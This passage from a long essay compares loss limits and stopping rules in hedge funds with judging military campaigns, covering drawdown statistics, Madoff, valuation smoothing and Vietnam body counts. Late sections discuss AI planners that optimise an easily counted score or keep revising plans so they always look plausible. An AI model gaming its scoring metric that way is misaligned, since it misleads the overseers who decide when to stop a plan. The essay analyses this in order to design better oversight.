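| Sharpe ratio | 5% depth, in yearly volatilities | 5% depth at 10% volatility | 5% length |
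|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 30% | 8.6 years |
| 1 | 1.5 | 15% | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7.5% | 6 months |

The length formula gives too high a figure at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, because very long drawdowns barely fit in a ten-year record. The correct length is about seven years, still far longer than most investors would wait. Halving the Sharpe ratio doubles the depth of drawdowns and quadruples their length, so mediocre strategies are much harder to judge than excellent ones.

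The example fund from the opening section had a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a volatility of 12% and a drawdown of 20%. Its 5% depth, the drawdown a sound fund of this kind would exceed 5% of the time, is 3.0 × 12%, or 36%. Over a long record, such a fund would be at least 20% below its peak about 19% of the time. The investors therefore have reason to ask questions but little statistical reason to leave.

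When a drawdown goes beyond the 5% line, the strategy may be sound but unlucky, its Sharpe ratio may be lower than the manager believed, or its returns may not follow Brownian motion. The test cannot distinguish bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio. Rej and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed ratio until the observed drawdown falls exactly on the 5% line. A manager who assumed a ratio of 1 and is down by two yearly volatilities would lower the assumption to 0.75. That is the highest ratio consistent with the drawdown at the 5% level, but a best estimate would also use the strategy's earlier record.

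The depth and length of a losing run are more informative together than either is alone. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, the 5% depth is about 0.95 times yearly volatility, and a sound strategy would very rarely fall that far in under two months. If one does, the overseer should suspect that its volatility has changed or that the model does not fit.

### Loss limits at multi-manager hedge funds

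Strict loss limits are most common at multi-manager hedge funds, which divide their capital among many teams that trade separately. According to Aurum's *Multi-strategy hedge fund primer* (2024), managers at these firms may agree in advance on the level of loss at which they must reduce risk and the level that ends their contracts.

Firms seldom publish their loss limits, but *Multi-Manager Funds* (Kmetko, 2014), a guide from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, describes those of several firms under Greek code names. "Epsilon" takes away half of a manager's allotted capital after a loss of 2.5%, and half of the remainder after a cumulative loss of 5%. At 7.5% it sells everything. "Rho" has a limit of 15%, but first cuts capital by a fifth after a loss of 7.5% and by another fifth after a further 3%. "Omicron" has a limit of 10% that its management can ignore, and the fund as a whole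 fell by about 20% in 2008.

Most of the 19 firms in the sample had soft limits or made exceptions, such as for traders with long service or unusually large profits. Kmetko therefore advises investors to look at how a firm has treated managers who lost money rather than compare stated limits.

Millennium, one of the largest multi-manager firms, has a reputation for strictness. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in eFinancialCareers' *32-year-old macro trader leaves $50m hedge fund job with possible clawback risk*, a manager there with $1 billion loses half the capital after a $50 million loss and probably the job after a $75 million loss. The trader in that headline left after a loss that had not reached the limit, so the firm also uses judgment. In early November 2026, Millennium applied the same approach to outsiders. *A Hedge Fund Drawdown Is Not a Credit Recalibration*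 (2026) reports that the firm withdrew more than $1.5 billion of leveraged capital from two external managers, Troluce and Axebrook, after both lost money.

To estimate how often a sound manager would breach a 7.5% limit, a firm needs the worst drawdown over the whole period, because it checks the limit every day. The 5% depth describes only a single date. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) estimated the worst drawdown by simulating thousands of strategies day by day. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, the median worst drawdown over five years was 1.37 times yearly volatility, and one strategy in ten exceeded 2.16 times. For a manager running at 5% volatility, those figures are 6.9% and 10.8%.

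(An earlier version of the simulation forced every strategy to finish with exactly the profit its Sharpe ratio implied. This removed the paths that ended badly, which tend to have the deepest drawdowns, and readers spotted the error. A firm that repeated it would set its limits too tight.)

The 7.5% limit lies between the two figures. The next table shows the share of managers who would breach it under the same Brownian model, with 5% volatility and daily checks.

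| True Sharpe ratio | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | 23% | 53% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 31% | 67% |
| 1 | 6% | 15% | 39% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 7% |

The limit removes most unskilled managers within five years, but it also removes about 39% of those with a Sharpe ratio of 1, whom most firms would be glad to keep. The share of dismissals that are false stops depends on whom the firm hired. Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 managers have a ratio of 1 and the other 20 have no skill. After two years, the limit would have dismissed about 12 skilled managers and 11 unskilled ones. More than half of the dismissals would be false stops, even though an unskilled manager is over three times as likely to breach the limit.

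The results depend heavily on the details of the rule. If the firm counts losses from the manager's starting capital rather than from the peak, only about 5% of managers with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would lose 7.5% within five years, but only 49% of managers with no skill would lose that much. Cutting capital in stages also helps, because a manager with half the capital loses money more slowly. If Millennium's rule halves the capital at $50 million and restores it as soon as losses fall back below that level, about 23% of managers with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would reach the final limit. However, managers would also recover more slowly while their capital was reduced.

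Managers can make a breach less likely by taking less risk. At 2.5% volatility, fewer than 2% of managers with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would breach the 7.5% loss limit in five years. But the limit would then catch only 34% of worthless managers, and a sound manager would earn half as much on the same capital. An overseer can therefore judge a loss limit only by comparing it with the strategy's volatility.

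eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist* cites the Wall Street Journal's figure that 15% to 20% of people leave Millennium each year, typically after losing more than 7.5%. Such turnover may look like proof that the firm weeds out bad managers. But under a single 7.5% limit and 5% volatility, managers with Sharpe ratios between 0.5 and 1 would leave at roughly that rate through ordinary bad luck. The comparison is rough, since some people leave for other reasons and the firm cuts capital before it dismisses anyone.

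### Returns that do not follow the simple model

Real returns depart from Brownian motion in ways that vary with the style of trading. Landolfi compared styles that all had a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and the same volatility over three years. In the Brownian case, one strategy in ten had a worst drawdown of more than 1.88 times yearly volatility. Among strategies that usually gain a little and occasionally lose a lot, one in ten had a worst drawdown of more than 2.48 times yearly volatility. Their median drawdown was smaller than in the Brownian case, so most looked safer than average during the three years.

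In Landolfi's figures for this style, the one-in-ten drawdown is 18% deeper than the Brownian model predicts at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and 73% deeper at a ratio of 2. A limit based on the simple formula is therefore least reliable for the strategies of this kind with the highest Sharpe ratios. These figures contradict Landolfi's own statement that the gaps between styles are widest at low ratios.

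Trend-following strategies lose small amounts often and occasionally gain a lot. Their near-worst drawdowns were only about 5% deeper than in the Brownian case, but their longest recoveries took about 8% longer, which an overseer who watches only the depth of drawdowns would miss.

The overseer also does not know the true Sharpe ratio. Landolfi uses this approximation for the standard error of a ratio S estimated from T years of returns:

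standard error = √((1 + S²/2) / T)

For a Sharpe ratio of 1 measured over three years, the standard error is 0.71, so the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 1.7. When Landolfi allowed for this uncertainty, the one-in-ten drawdown rose from 1.88 to 2.32 times yearly volatility, and the matching recovery time rose from 1.8 to 2.4 years. His formula is deliberately cautious. The usual version for daily data gives a standard error of 0.58, which would make the effect somewhat smaller but still large.

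A bad day or month may also make the next one more likely to be bad. Firms usually convert daily volatility to yearly by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which assumes that the days are independent. If losses persist, the yearly figure is too low, and so is any drawdown limit based on it. In one of Landolfi's simulations, moderate persistence doubled the one-in-ten drawdown although daily volatility had not changed. When he instead matched the strategies on three-year volatility, the persistent ones had shallower drawdowns. The problem came mostly from the conversion, so a firm can reduce it by estimating volatility from monthly or quarterly returns.

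### The triple penance rule

A manager who survives a deep loss then faces the question of how long the overseer should wait for a recovery. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, found a surprisingly general answer for returns that are independent and normally distributed. Take the loss from the start that a sound strategy has only a 5% chance of exceeding at time t:

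loss(t) = 1.645 × σ × √t − μ × t

At first the random term dominates and the loss grows. Later the drift catches up, because it grows in proportion to time while the random term grows with the square root of time. The loss is largest at t = (1.645 × σ / 2μ)² and returns to zero at four times that value of t, so recovery takes three times as long as the fall, whatever the Sharpe ratio.

For a ratio of 1, the boundary reaches its lowest point after about eight months, at a loss of 0.68 times the yearly volatility, and returns to zero after 2.7 years. For a ratio of 0.5, it reaches its lowest point after 2.7 years and returns to zero after almost 11. The rule describes the limit of what is plausible for a sound strategy, so a particular fund may recover faster or more slowly than the boundary does.

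Hedge fund returns are often not independent from month to month. Bailey and López de Prado conclude that ignoring this can understate a strategy's potential losses by as much as 70%. They also estimate that some hedge funds may be dismissing more than three times as many skilled managers as they are willing to dismiss. A firm willing to dismiss 5% of its skilled managers by mistake would then be dismissing more than 15%. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not from dismissed managers' later records, but it agrees with what the drawdown tables suggest.

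CAIA, a professional association for alternative investments, summarises a test on hedge fund indices from 1990 to 2013. When the calculation allowed for correlation between months, the ratio of recovery time to the length of the initial fall dropped from three to as little as 1.6. CAIA takes this as good news for patient investors. But positive correlation also makes the initial fall longer, so a smaller ratio need not mean a shorter wait.

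The formulas imply that a better manager should have a tighter limit, since a higher Sharpe ratio makes deep drawdowns less likely. In practice, firms often give their best managers more room. Bailey and López de Prado attribute this partly to correlated returns, which make the simple limits too tight. Firms also have an economic reason to do so, because they lose more by wrongly dismissing an excellent manager than a mediocre one.

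### Tests that an overseer can read every day

An overseer who checks a sound strategy against a 5% threshold every day has far more than a 5% chance of wrongly stopping it at some point, because each day gives it another chance to cross the threshold. For example, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 5% chance of being below its peak by 1.5 times its annual volatility on a given day, but a 39% chance of falling that far at some point in five years. Qu and colleagues designed their frozen referee to allow for constant checking, and they use a related test, the e-detector, to decide when to remove an admitted factor from the portfolio.

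The e-detector runs the referee's bet in reverse. It starts from a minimum useful edge, an average daily score of 0.015, and its imaginary account gains whenever the day's score X falls below that minimum:

account today = account yesterday × (1 + λ × (0.015 − X))

The detector again fixes the stake λ in advance, and it adjusts the scores for correlation between days. A factor may fail at any time, so the detector opens a new account every day and adds up the accounts. With only one account, losses from when the factor still worked would hide later signs of failure. The factor leaves the portfolio when the total reaches 1,260, the number of trading days in five years.

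A threshold of 1,260 guarantees that a factor that keeps its minimum edge will run for at least 1,260 days on average before the detector wrongly retires it. While the factor keeps that edge, none of the accounts tends to grow, so the total rises on average by no more than 1 a day, the amount each new account adds. This guarantee is fairly weak for a portfolio that runs for ten years, but the simulated results were much better. Over ten years, the detector wrongly retired between 0.5% and 1.5% of healthy factors when daily scores were at most mildly correlated, and 8.5% when the correlation was stronger. For factors that had really decayed, the median delay was 204 to 322 trading days (roughly 10 to 15 months).

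A higher threshold means fewer false stops and later true ones. Qu and colleagues give a formula for how long a betting test typically takes, which in terms of the Sharpe ratio becomes:

years needed ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / SR²

If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses its edge entirely, a test with a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a working strategy needs about six years to detect the failure. A test with a 1% chance needs about nine. For a strategy that had a ratio of 2, the waits are about 18 months and 28 months.

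The e-detector is this fast because its data are unusually rich. Each daily score draws on some 500 stocks, and even the minimum edge corresponds to a yearly ratio of about 2 for the scores. An overseer who saw only the profits of a typical fund would have to wait much longer.

### Why a loss limit has little power in a single campaign

A military campaign may last weeks or months, and even under the assumptions most favourable to a loss limit that is too short. Suppose an overseer accepts a 5% chance of stopping a sound strategy. The best possible test based only on profits then detects a worthless strategy with probability

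Z(SR × √T − 1.645)

where T is the length of the record in years, SR is the ratio that a sound strategy would have, and Z converts a number into a normal probability. For a Sharpe ratio of 1, the test catches 72% of worthless strategies in five years and 26% in one year. In three months it catches 13%, hardly more than the 5% of sound strategies it stops by mistake. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, rules out anything better under this model. No drawdown limit can beat these figures, however cleverly a firm designs it.

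A commander gets information more often than an investor who sees only yearly profits, but each day's fighting depends heavily on the last. In a hypothetical 90-day offensive, a sound plan gains an average of 1 kilometre a day and a flawed plan gains nothing on average, both with a daily standard deviation of 3 kilometres. If the days were independent, a rule of stopping when the total gain after 90 days was below 43 kilometres would end 5% of sound offensives and 94% of flawed ones.

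Suppose the correlation between one day and the next is 0.8, because the same units are fighting over the same ground in the same weather. The 90 days then provide about as much information as ten independent ones. To keep false stops at 5%, the commander would have to continue until the army was 47 kilometres behind its starting line. This rule would catch only 29% of flawed offensives by the ninetieth day. By the betting formula, a test that the commander could check every day would typically need about 54 independent observations, around five times the campaign's ten.

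These calculations also assume that we know the average gain and normal variation of a sound plan. An investor can estimate both from the strategy's past results, but a campaign plan has none. A simulator could supply the numbers, but mistakes in its rules could make them wrong.

A sound plan does not have to progress steadily. Planners may expect heavy losses while engineers clear a minefield, then a rapid advance. In Normandy in 1944, the Allied armies were far behind their planned advance by late July, but they then broke out and reached the Seine in late August, ahead of schedule. Under a rule that assumed steady progress, the seven weeks before the breakout would have counted as evidence that the campaign was failing.

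Commanders can still set a loss limit because a government may refuse to lose more than a certain number of soldiers or ships for a given objective, whatever the prospects of success. Reaching that limit gives little evidence of whether the plan is sound.

### Evidence that would tell a commander more

Some campaigns contain many small engagements that resemble one another, such as drone strikes on supply trucks. Here the overseer can count successes. If each attempt is independent and should succeed with probability p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed success rate falls short of p by t or more after N attempts:

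chance ≤ e^(−2 × t² × N)

*A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (Egger and Vestal, 2025) proposes using the inequality to monitor trading strategies. The inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that a strategy would fall this far short of its expected success rate by chance. Suppose a drone tactic should succeed 60% of the time but has managed only 40%. After 12 attempts the bound is 38%, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the tactic has failed. After 40 attempts it is 4%. The bound is conservative, and an exact calculation would put the probability below 5% after only 25 attempts. The paper also applies the bound to correlated trades, for which it does not hold in general. For example, ten drone failures caused by the same jammer should count as closer to one failure than to ten.

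Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the overseer looks once, after a number of attempts chosen in advance. With a betting account, the overseer can check after every attempt. The account starts at 1, and the overseer multiplies it by 1.5 after each failure and by two thirds after each success. As long as every attempt has at least a 60% chance of success given what came before, the chance of the account ever reaching 20 is again at most 5%. Eight failures in a row would take the account from 1 to 25.6. If the true success rate is 40%, the account typically needs about 37 attempts to reach 20. The overseer can also open new accounts during the campaign, as the e-detector does, to detect when a tactic that once worked has stopped working because the enemy adapted.

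The attempts have to be comparable. A tactic may seem to be failing because the remaining targets are the best defended, or succeeding because the operators have moved on to easier ones. Even a correct verdict on the tactic doesn't show whether the wider strategy is working, since drones may hit every truck while the enemy brings supplies in by rail.

Large operations are rarely repeated, but the forecasts that build a planning system's track record can also test the plan itself. The system would assign a probability to each forecast, such as that the enemy's reserve division will move south by day 6 or that a captured port will be handling 2,000 tons a day by day 12.

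An overseer can learn more from a few good predictions than from months of daily totals. Suppose each prediction is 90% likely to come true if the plan is sound and 50% likely if it is flawed. The overseer again starts the account at 1, then multiplies it by 5 after each miss and by 5/9 after each hit. Two misses at the start take it to 25, past the threshold of 20. If three of the first five predictions miss, the account stands at about 39, and an overseer who began with 80% confidence in the plan should then have about 9%.

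This depends on choosing predictions that would probably turn out wrong if the plan were flawed. Predicting that the enemy will resist is a poor test, because almost any plan would get that right. The predictions must also be reasonably independent, because one blocked road could make five deliveries late and count as five misses. The probabilities need support from the planning system's record in exercises and earlier operations, since a system that is right only 70% of the time when it claims 90% would cause many false stops.

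An AI planner can rewrite its plan every hour. If each version brings new predictions, the system can always present a plan that fits the latest events. The office that scores the predictions should therefore keep scoring the original ones after the plan changes. Some will fail because the plan changed sensibly in response to new information, and the commander can allow for that. But if a plan needs constant revision to remain plausible, that is also evidence that the strategy may be failing.

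The French general Robert Nivelle made an unusually clear prediction in 1917. He promised that his offensive on the Aisne would break through within 48 hours and that he would call it off if it did not. His armies attacked on 16 April and failed to break through, but the offensive continued into May. Parts of the army mutinied, and the government replaced Nivelle with Philippe Pétain.

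## Measuring results: market prices, false accounts and battlefield indicators

Loss limits and scored predictions are only as reliable as the figures they use. If the people running a strategy also produce its results, they can make a failing strategy look healthy by inventing figures or delaying bad ones. Investors guard against this mainly with market prices, for which commanders have only partial substitutes.

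### What a market price gives the overseer

Marking to market, or valuing holdings at current market prices, lets people supervise a strategy they cannot follow. Suppose a fund holds 2 million shares in a listed company. A custodian, usually a bank that keeps the fund's securities, confirms the number of shares, and the stock exchange publishes the closing price. If the price falls from $50 to $45 in a day, the overseer knows that the fund has lost $10 million on the shares, even without knowing why it bought them.

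A market price is hard to fake because it comes from trades in which other people risk their own money. It also reflects expectations. If investors learn in March that a company will lose its main customer in December, its shares fall in March. Prices also put costs and gains in the same unit. A fund that spends $10 million on bonds has less cash, but its accounts also show what the bonds are worth, so the purchase does not look like a loss.

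All this depends on an honest count of what the fund owns as well as an honest price.

### Madoff and the missing shares

The New York broker Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier clients with money from later ones, until he confessed in December 2008. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and to limit the risk with options on a stock index. His firm chose the trades, reported them to clients and acted as custodian, so the clients had no independent record of their holdings. Their statements listed real companies at real prices, but Madoff had not bought the shares.

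Exposing Madoff did not require understanding his strategy. Consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) obtained data from the central depository, which records how many shares each broker holds. On 26 January 2005, Madoff's firm held 90,200 shares in a sample of 14 large companies. Its trade confirmations to just one client fund listed 35,682,300 shares in the same companies, almost 400 times as many. Trading volumes did not match either. On 14 March 2005, another client's statements showed trades in 1,643,600 Oracle shares, while Madoff's whole firm had reported about 136,850 to the Nasdaq stock market.

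Investors and their auditors had no access to these records, but they could see other warning signs. Madoff claimed to trade more index options than the exchange's volume allowed, and nobody could find the dealers on the other side of those trades. His returns were also implausibly smooth. Harry Markopolos, an analyst who repeatedly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), counted seven losing months in fourteen and a half years. If monthly returns follow a normal distribution, a fund that loses so rarely would have an average yearly return about six times its yearly volatility.

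The SEC could have demanded the depository's records at any time. Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that between 1992 and 2008 the agency received six substantive complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In 1992 examiners looked at depository records, but they got them from Madoff. For a later examination, staff drafted a request for trading data from the brokers' self-regulatory body but did not send it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005 a bank that Madoff had named as clearing his trades replied that his account showed no activity, and nobody followed up. Talking Points Memo reported that Madoff once gave examiners his depository account number and assumed they would catch him.

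Kotz also found that many private firms saw the same warning signs and stayed away. The SEC's examinations reassured other investors, and Madoff mentioned them to anyone who hesitated. An inspection that relies on the strategist's own records can therefore do more harm than no inspection. The SEC tightened its custody rules in December 2009, and many advisers who control clients' assets must now have a surprise check each year by an independent accountant.

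### Assets without a live price

Even an honest manager may report losses late. A fund may own loans, property or bonds that last changed hands months ago, and the manager then has to estimate their value from a model, an appraisal or an average of dealers' quotes. These methods tend to carry old prices forward. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, treat the reported return as a weighted average of recent true returns. With three months of smoothing, this gives:

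reported return = w₀ × this month's true return + w₁ × last month's + w₂ × the month before's

The weights add up to 1, so the long-run average is correct. But the reported volatility is too low, because it equals the true volatility multiplied by √(w₀² + w₁² + w₂²). The Sharpe ratio is too high by the same factor.

The example fund from the opening section had a volatility of 12% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would report a volatility of 7.4% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.81. If its assets lost 20% in one month and then stayed flat, the reported loss would reach about 10% that month, 16% the next and 20% the month after. An overseer with a drawdown limit of 15% would act a month late. Anyone who withdrew at the first month's reported value would take out too much, at the expense of the investors who stayed.

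Smoothing also leads the overseer to set the wrong limit. Applied to the reported figures, the drawdown formula in the previous section implies that a sound fund would be more than 14% below its peak only 5% of the time. The correct figure for this fund is 36%. The overseer would hear about a loss late and then overreact to it.

An outsider can often detect smoothing from the returns alone, because it makes each month's return resemble the one before. With these weights, the correlation between neighbouring months would be about 0.55, while for a fund of heavily traded shares it is usually close to zero. Getmansky and colleagues applied their model to 908 hedge funds and found that the amount of smoothing varied considerably with investing style. They also offer a Sharpe ratio corrected for smoothing. An outsider cannot tell from the correlation whether a manager is smoothing on purpose.

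Some traders choose prices to hide losses. In 2012, JPMorgan traders in London valued their positions using prices within the range dealers were quoting, but at the end that made their losses look smaller. The banks on the other side of the trades used different values and disputed how much collateral was due. JPMorgan's managers could have used these disputes as an independent check on the traders' values. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

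### Steady gains and rare, very large losses

Even accurate daily prices give little warning about a strategy that gains steadily and occasionally loses a huge amount. For example, a seller of insurance against market crashes collects premiums in ordinary years and pays out in a crash.

Suppose two funds sell such insurance. Each earns about 8% more than government bills in a normal year, with a volatility of 2%, and loses 80% in a crash year. They differ only in how likely a crash is to hit their positions.

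| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the 80% loss | 2% | 10% |
| True average return above bills | 6.2% | −0.8% |
| True Sharpe ratio | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Sharpe ratio in a record without a crash | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of ten years without a crash | 82% | 35% |

Fund A is a reasonable investment and Fund B loses money on average, but their records look the same until a crash. After ten years without a crash, an investor who began with no idea which fund they held should be only 70% confident that it is Fund A. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 35 such years. A drawdown limit does not help either, because the whole loss may occur before anyone can sell.

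A Credit Suisse note that paid off when markets stayed calm nearly tripled in value in 2017, then lost about 96% on 5 February 2018. The bank had published the note's trading rule, so buyers could have worked out beforehand what a sudden jump in volatility would do to it. To judge such a strategy, an overseer has to look at its positions and estimate what they would lose in a crash. Investors in a secretive fund cannot do this, so they must rely on its risk manager or lenders to do it.

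Fraud, stale prices and hidden crash risk can all produce an extremely high Sharpe ratio. An overseer who sees one should check custody, pricing and positions before giving the strategy more money.

Military plans can carry the same hidden risk. In the autumn of 1944, American commanders held the Ardennes with only a few divisions so that they could attack elsewhere. The front there stayed quiet for weeks, but the commanders could learn little about the danger from that quiet. In December, more than 200,000 German troops attacked through the Ardennes.

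### What could stand in for a price in war

An offensive in progress has no market price. Perhaps the nearest equivalent was in the American Civil War, when traders in New York priced the Union's paper dollars in gold. The price moved with news from the front, and the traders were independent of the generals. But they were judging the Union's finances and the whole war, not one commander's plan. In July 1864, when a Confederate force threatened Washington, a paper dollar bought only about 35 cents in gold, yet the main Confederate army surrendered nine months later.

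Commanders mostly rely on physical indicators instead.

| Indicator | Usual source of the figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | The army's units and hospitals | A good plan may accept heavy losses early on |
| Ground | Field reports, satellites and drones | An army may give up ground deliberately or capture ground of little use |
| Supplies | The army's depots | Full depots do not show that the operation is achieving anything |
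| Enemy losses | Often the units that claim to have caused them | The enemy can hide or fake them |

Casualties and lost ground are hard to interpret because a plan that is working may also produce them. An army can count the soldiers it lost in taking a hill, but the hill has no agreed value, as a bond held by a fund does. In 1812 the Russian army retreated for hundreds of miles and gave up Moscow, and Napoleon then lost most of his army on the way home. Historians disagree about how much of the retreat was planned, but under a rule based on lost ground it would have counted as a failure whether it was planned or not.

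An army can also get its own side's figures wrong. In *The War in Numbers*, Moïse describes how the American command in Vietnam discovered in late 1967 that it had been counting only South Vietnamese soldiers who died soon after being hit. Adding those who later died of their wounds raised the 1966 death toll from 9,469 to 11,953. Some South Vietnamese officers also kept non-existent soldiers on their rolls and pocketed the pay. American estimates of these "ghosts" ranged from 10% to 20% of the force.

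The enemy can manipulate battlefield indicators too. During the Kosovo war of 1999, Yugoslav troops set out dummy tanks for NATO aircraft to bomb. A trader usually has to keep spending money to distort a share price, but a dummy tank is cheap. Automatic limits on military AI would need some measure of escalation, so they would face similar deception.

### The body count in Vietnam

American forces in Vietnam could seldom measure progress by captured cities, and their government did not let them launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. The command hoped instead to kill or disable enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them, and it made the count of bodies on the battlefield one of its main indicators. Moïse reports that a low count could hurt an officer's chances of promotion, and that officers commonly inflated the count by including dead civilians or inventing figures.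 Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded US forces in the 1991 war with Iraq, recalled callers on the radio telling him to make up a number.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 64% replied. According to Jones, 61% of respondents thought the body counts were "often inflated", and 55% considered the kill ratio a misleading guide to progress.

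The overall total may still have been roughly right despite the false reports. Many soldiers died from disease, or from shells and bombs in places where nobody could count them, and Moïse thinks these deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, puts the error in the headquarters total at no more than 15% or 20%. He also points out that headquarters collected more than 180 measures and knew the body count's limits. But even if the errors cancelled out nationally, they would still distort a general's comparison of two brigades.

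According to Askonas, the worst damage occurred in the field, where superiors judged officers by numbers the officers collected themselves. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. A captured weapon is harder to invent than a body, so the ratio should have raised the suspicion that many of the dead were civilians, but the division's commander received a promotion.

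Even a perfect count of enemy dead would have misled the Americans about their progress. As Askonas notes, they badly underestimated how many deaths North Vietnam would accept. The enemy also largely controlled its own losses, because it could often avoid battle.

To know whether the enemy was running out of soldiers, the command also needed to know how many soldiers the enemy had. In 1967 military and CIA analysts were moving towards a total of well over 400,000, but the command had already told the press 297,000. Its leaders worried about how the press would react to an increase. They dropped militias and political workers from the total and pressed analysts to keep the remaining figures low. One category had stayed at exactly 39,175 people from January 1966 to October 1967, which was as suspicious as Madoff's smooth returns. When the enemy launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January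 1968, the official estimate of North Vietnamese regulars in the South was 55,744. By July the command had raised its estimate for that January to 93,501. The CIA was an independent source for the government, but this did little good while the command could decide which number became official.

Control of territory was not a much better guide than the body count. American and South Vietnamese officials rated the security of each hamlet, and Moïse considers these ratings more realistic than the body count, despite pressure to inflate them. The number of hamlets under reasonably secure government control fell from 5,331 in January 1968 to 4,679 in May. But the communist forces suffered such heavy losses in the offensive that caused this fall that the number reached 9,174 two years after the offensive began. The ratings would have misled a commander who stopped because of them in May 1968, since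 the trend later reversed, and also one who trusted them in 1970, since South Vietnam lost the war to a conventional invasion in 1975.

### When the planner aims at the score

An AI planner can repeat the mistake if its designers reward it for easily counted results. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental US Army system in which a language model drafts plans and a simulation scores them. A plan gains 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain, and loses 10 when friendly units are lost or retreat. If these points apply to each unit, a plan that destroys five enemy units and loses two friendly ones scores 30. A plan that seizes a bridge behind the enemy, who then withdraws without a fight, scores 10, although most commanders would prefer it. A planned withdrawal also loses as many points as the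 destruction of the unit.

Gallitelli compares this scoring to the body count and objects that it leaves out civilians, the enemy's will to fight and uncertainty about where units are. He still considers numerical measures indispensable for deciding how large a force a task needs. COA-GPT is a research prototype and a commander chooses among its plans, so a flawed score need not lead to a bad decision. The danger is greater if the overseer later uses the same score to decide whether the plan is working, because the planner has already searched for ways to raise it.

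Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, use a small model to explain why an overseer may learn very little from a measure that guides behaviour well. An officer knows whether the enemy is weak or strong and chooses a direct or an indirect attack, while the overseer sees only a score. The war can end once its true value to the overseer reaches 10.

| Enemy | Attack | True value | Score 1 | Score 2 |
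|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 |

An officer who wants the highest Score 1 always chooses the right attack. But the result is 1 whether the enemy is weak or strong, so the overseer cannot tell that the war is won, and the war continues. With Score 2, the result reveals the enemy's strength, but an officer who wants the highest score always chooses the wrong attack. Blanken and Lepore also show that if an officer is trying to maximize the score and the overseer is unsure of this, the overseer will think success is closer than it is.

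An overseer should therefore avoid using the same number to reward the planner and to decide when to stop. Askonas makes the related point that the body count in Vietnam would have remained useful if headquarters could have collected it in secret. For an AI planner, this means keeping the stopping measure out of its instructions, its training and the simulations that score its plans.

### Separate reports and indicators named in advance

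These failures are a reason to have people with no stake in the plan measure its results. In 1941 British bomber crews returned from night raids on Germany with encouraging reports. An aide to Winston Churchill asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, to check them against photographs taken during the raids. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he found that only one in three of the aircraft credited with attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the industrial Ruhr, only one in ten had.

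Bensusan-Butt needed no theory of air power to show that the plan was failing. The Royal Air Force then improved its navigation, but it also changed its aim from hitting particular economic targets to wearing down German morale by bombing cities. Crews could find a city more easily, but the overseers could no longer measure results as reliably, because nobody knew how to measure morale or how much damage to it would win the war.

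A modern army could lose this kind of independence without noticing. If one AI system combines the intelligence reports, drafts the plan and assesses the damage from each strike, it is in the same position as Madoff's firm, which managed its clients' money and also told them what they owned. The office that scores the planner's forecasts therefore needs its own access to the raw images and reports, and it needs to report directly to whoever can stop the plan.

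Naming the indicators in advance also helps, as it does with a plan's predictions. In May 2007 the US Congress wrote 18 benchmarks for the Iraqi government into law, based on commitments Iraq had first made in June 2006. The Bush administration had to report whether progress was satisfactory, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, had to report whether Iraq had met each benchmark. In *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq*, Walker (2007), the head of that office, testified that Iraq had met three benchmarks, partly met four and missed eleven.

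Some of the benchmarks were poor measures. The auditors could not establish whether sectarian violence had fallen, because that required knowing the attackers' motives. They could count attacks on civilians, and the daily average had not changed between February and July. The State and Defense Departments disputed some of the ratings, but it was clear which benchmarks they disputed. Their disagreements would have been harder to identify if the only question had been whether progress was "satisfactory".

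The law came several months after President George W. Bush had ordered more troops to Iraq, and most of the benchmarks concerned Iraqi politics and security forces rather than the American plan. The extra troops stayed after the auditors' report, and violence fell sharply over the following year. Historians still disagree about how much the troops contributed to the decline, but a rule requiring their withdrawal if the benchmarks were missed could well have led to a false stop.

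## Whether stopping at a loss leaves you better off

Stopping a losing strategy helps only if the money would do better elsewhere from then on, because stopping does not recover the loss that an overseer can learn from reliable figures. An investor can compare the strategy's likely future return with the interest on government bills. A commander has to compare the likely result of continuing a campaign with what the army could still save by halting, which is much harder to estimate.

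### The stopping premium

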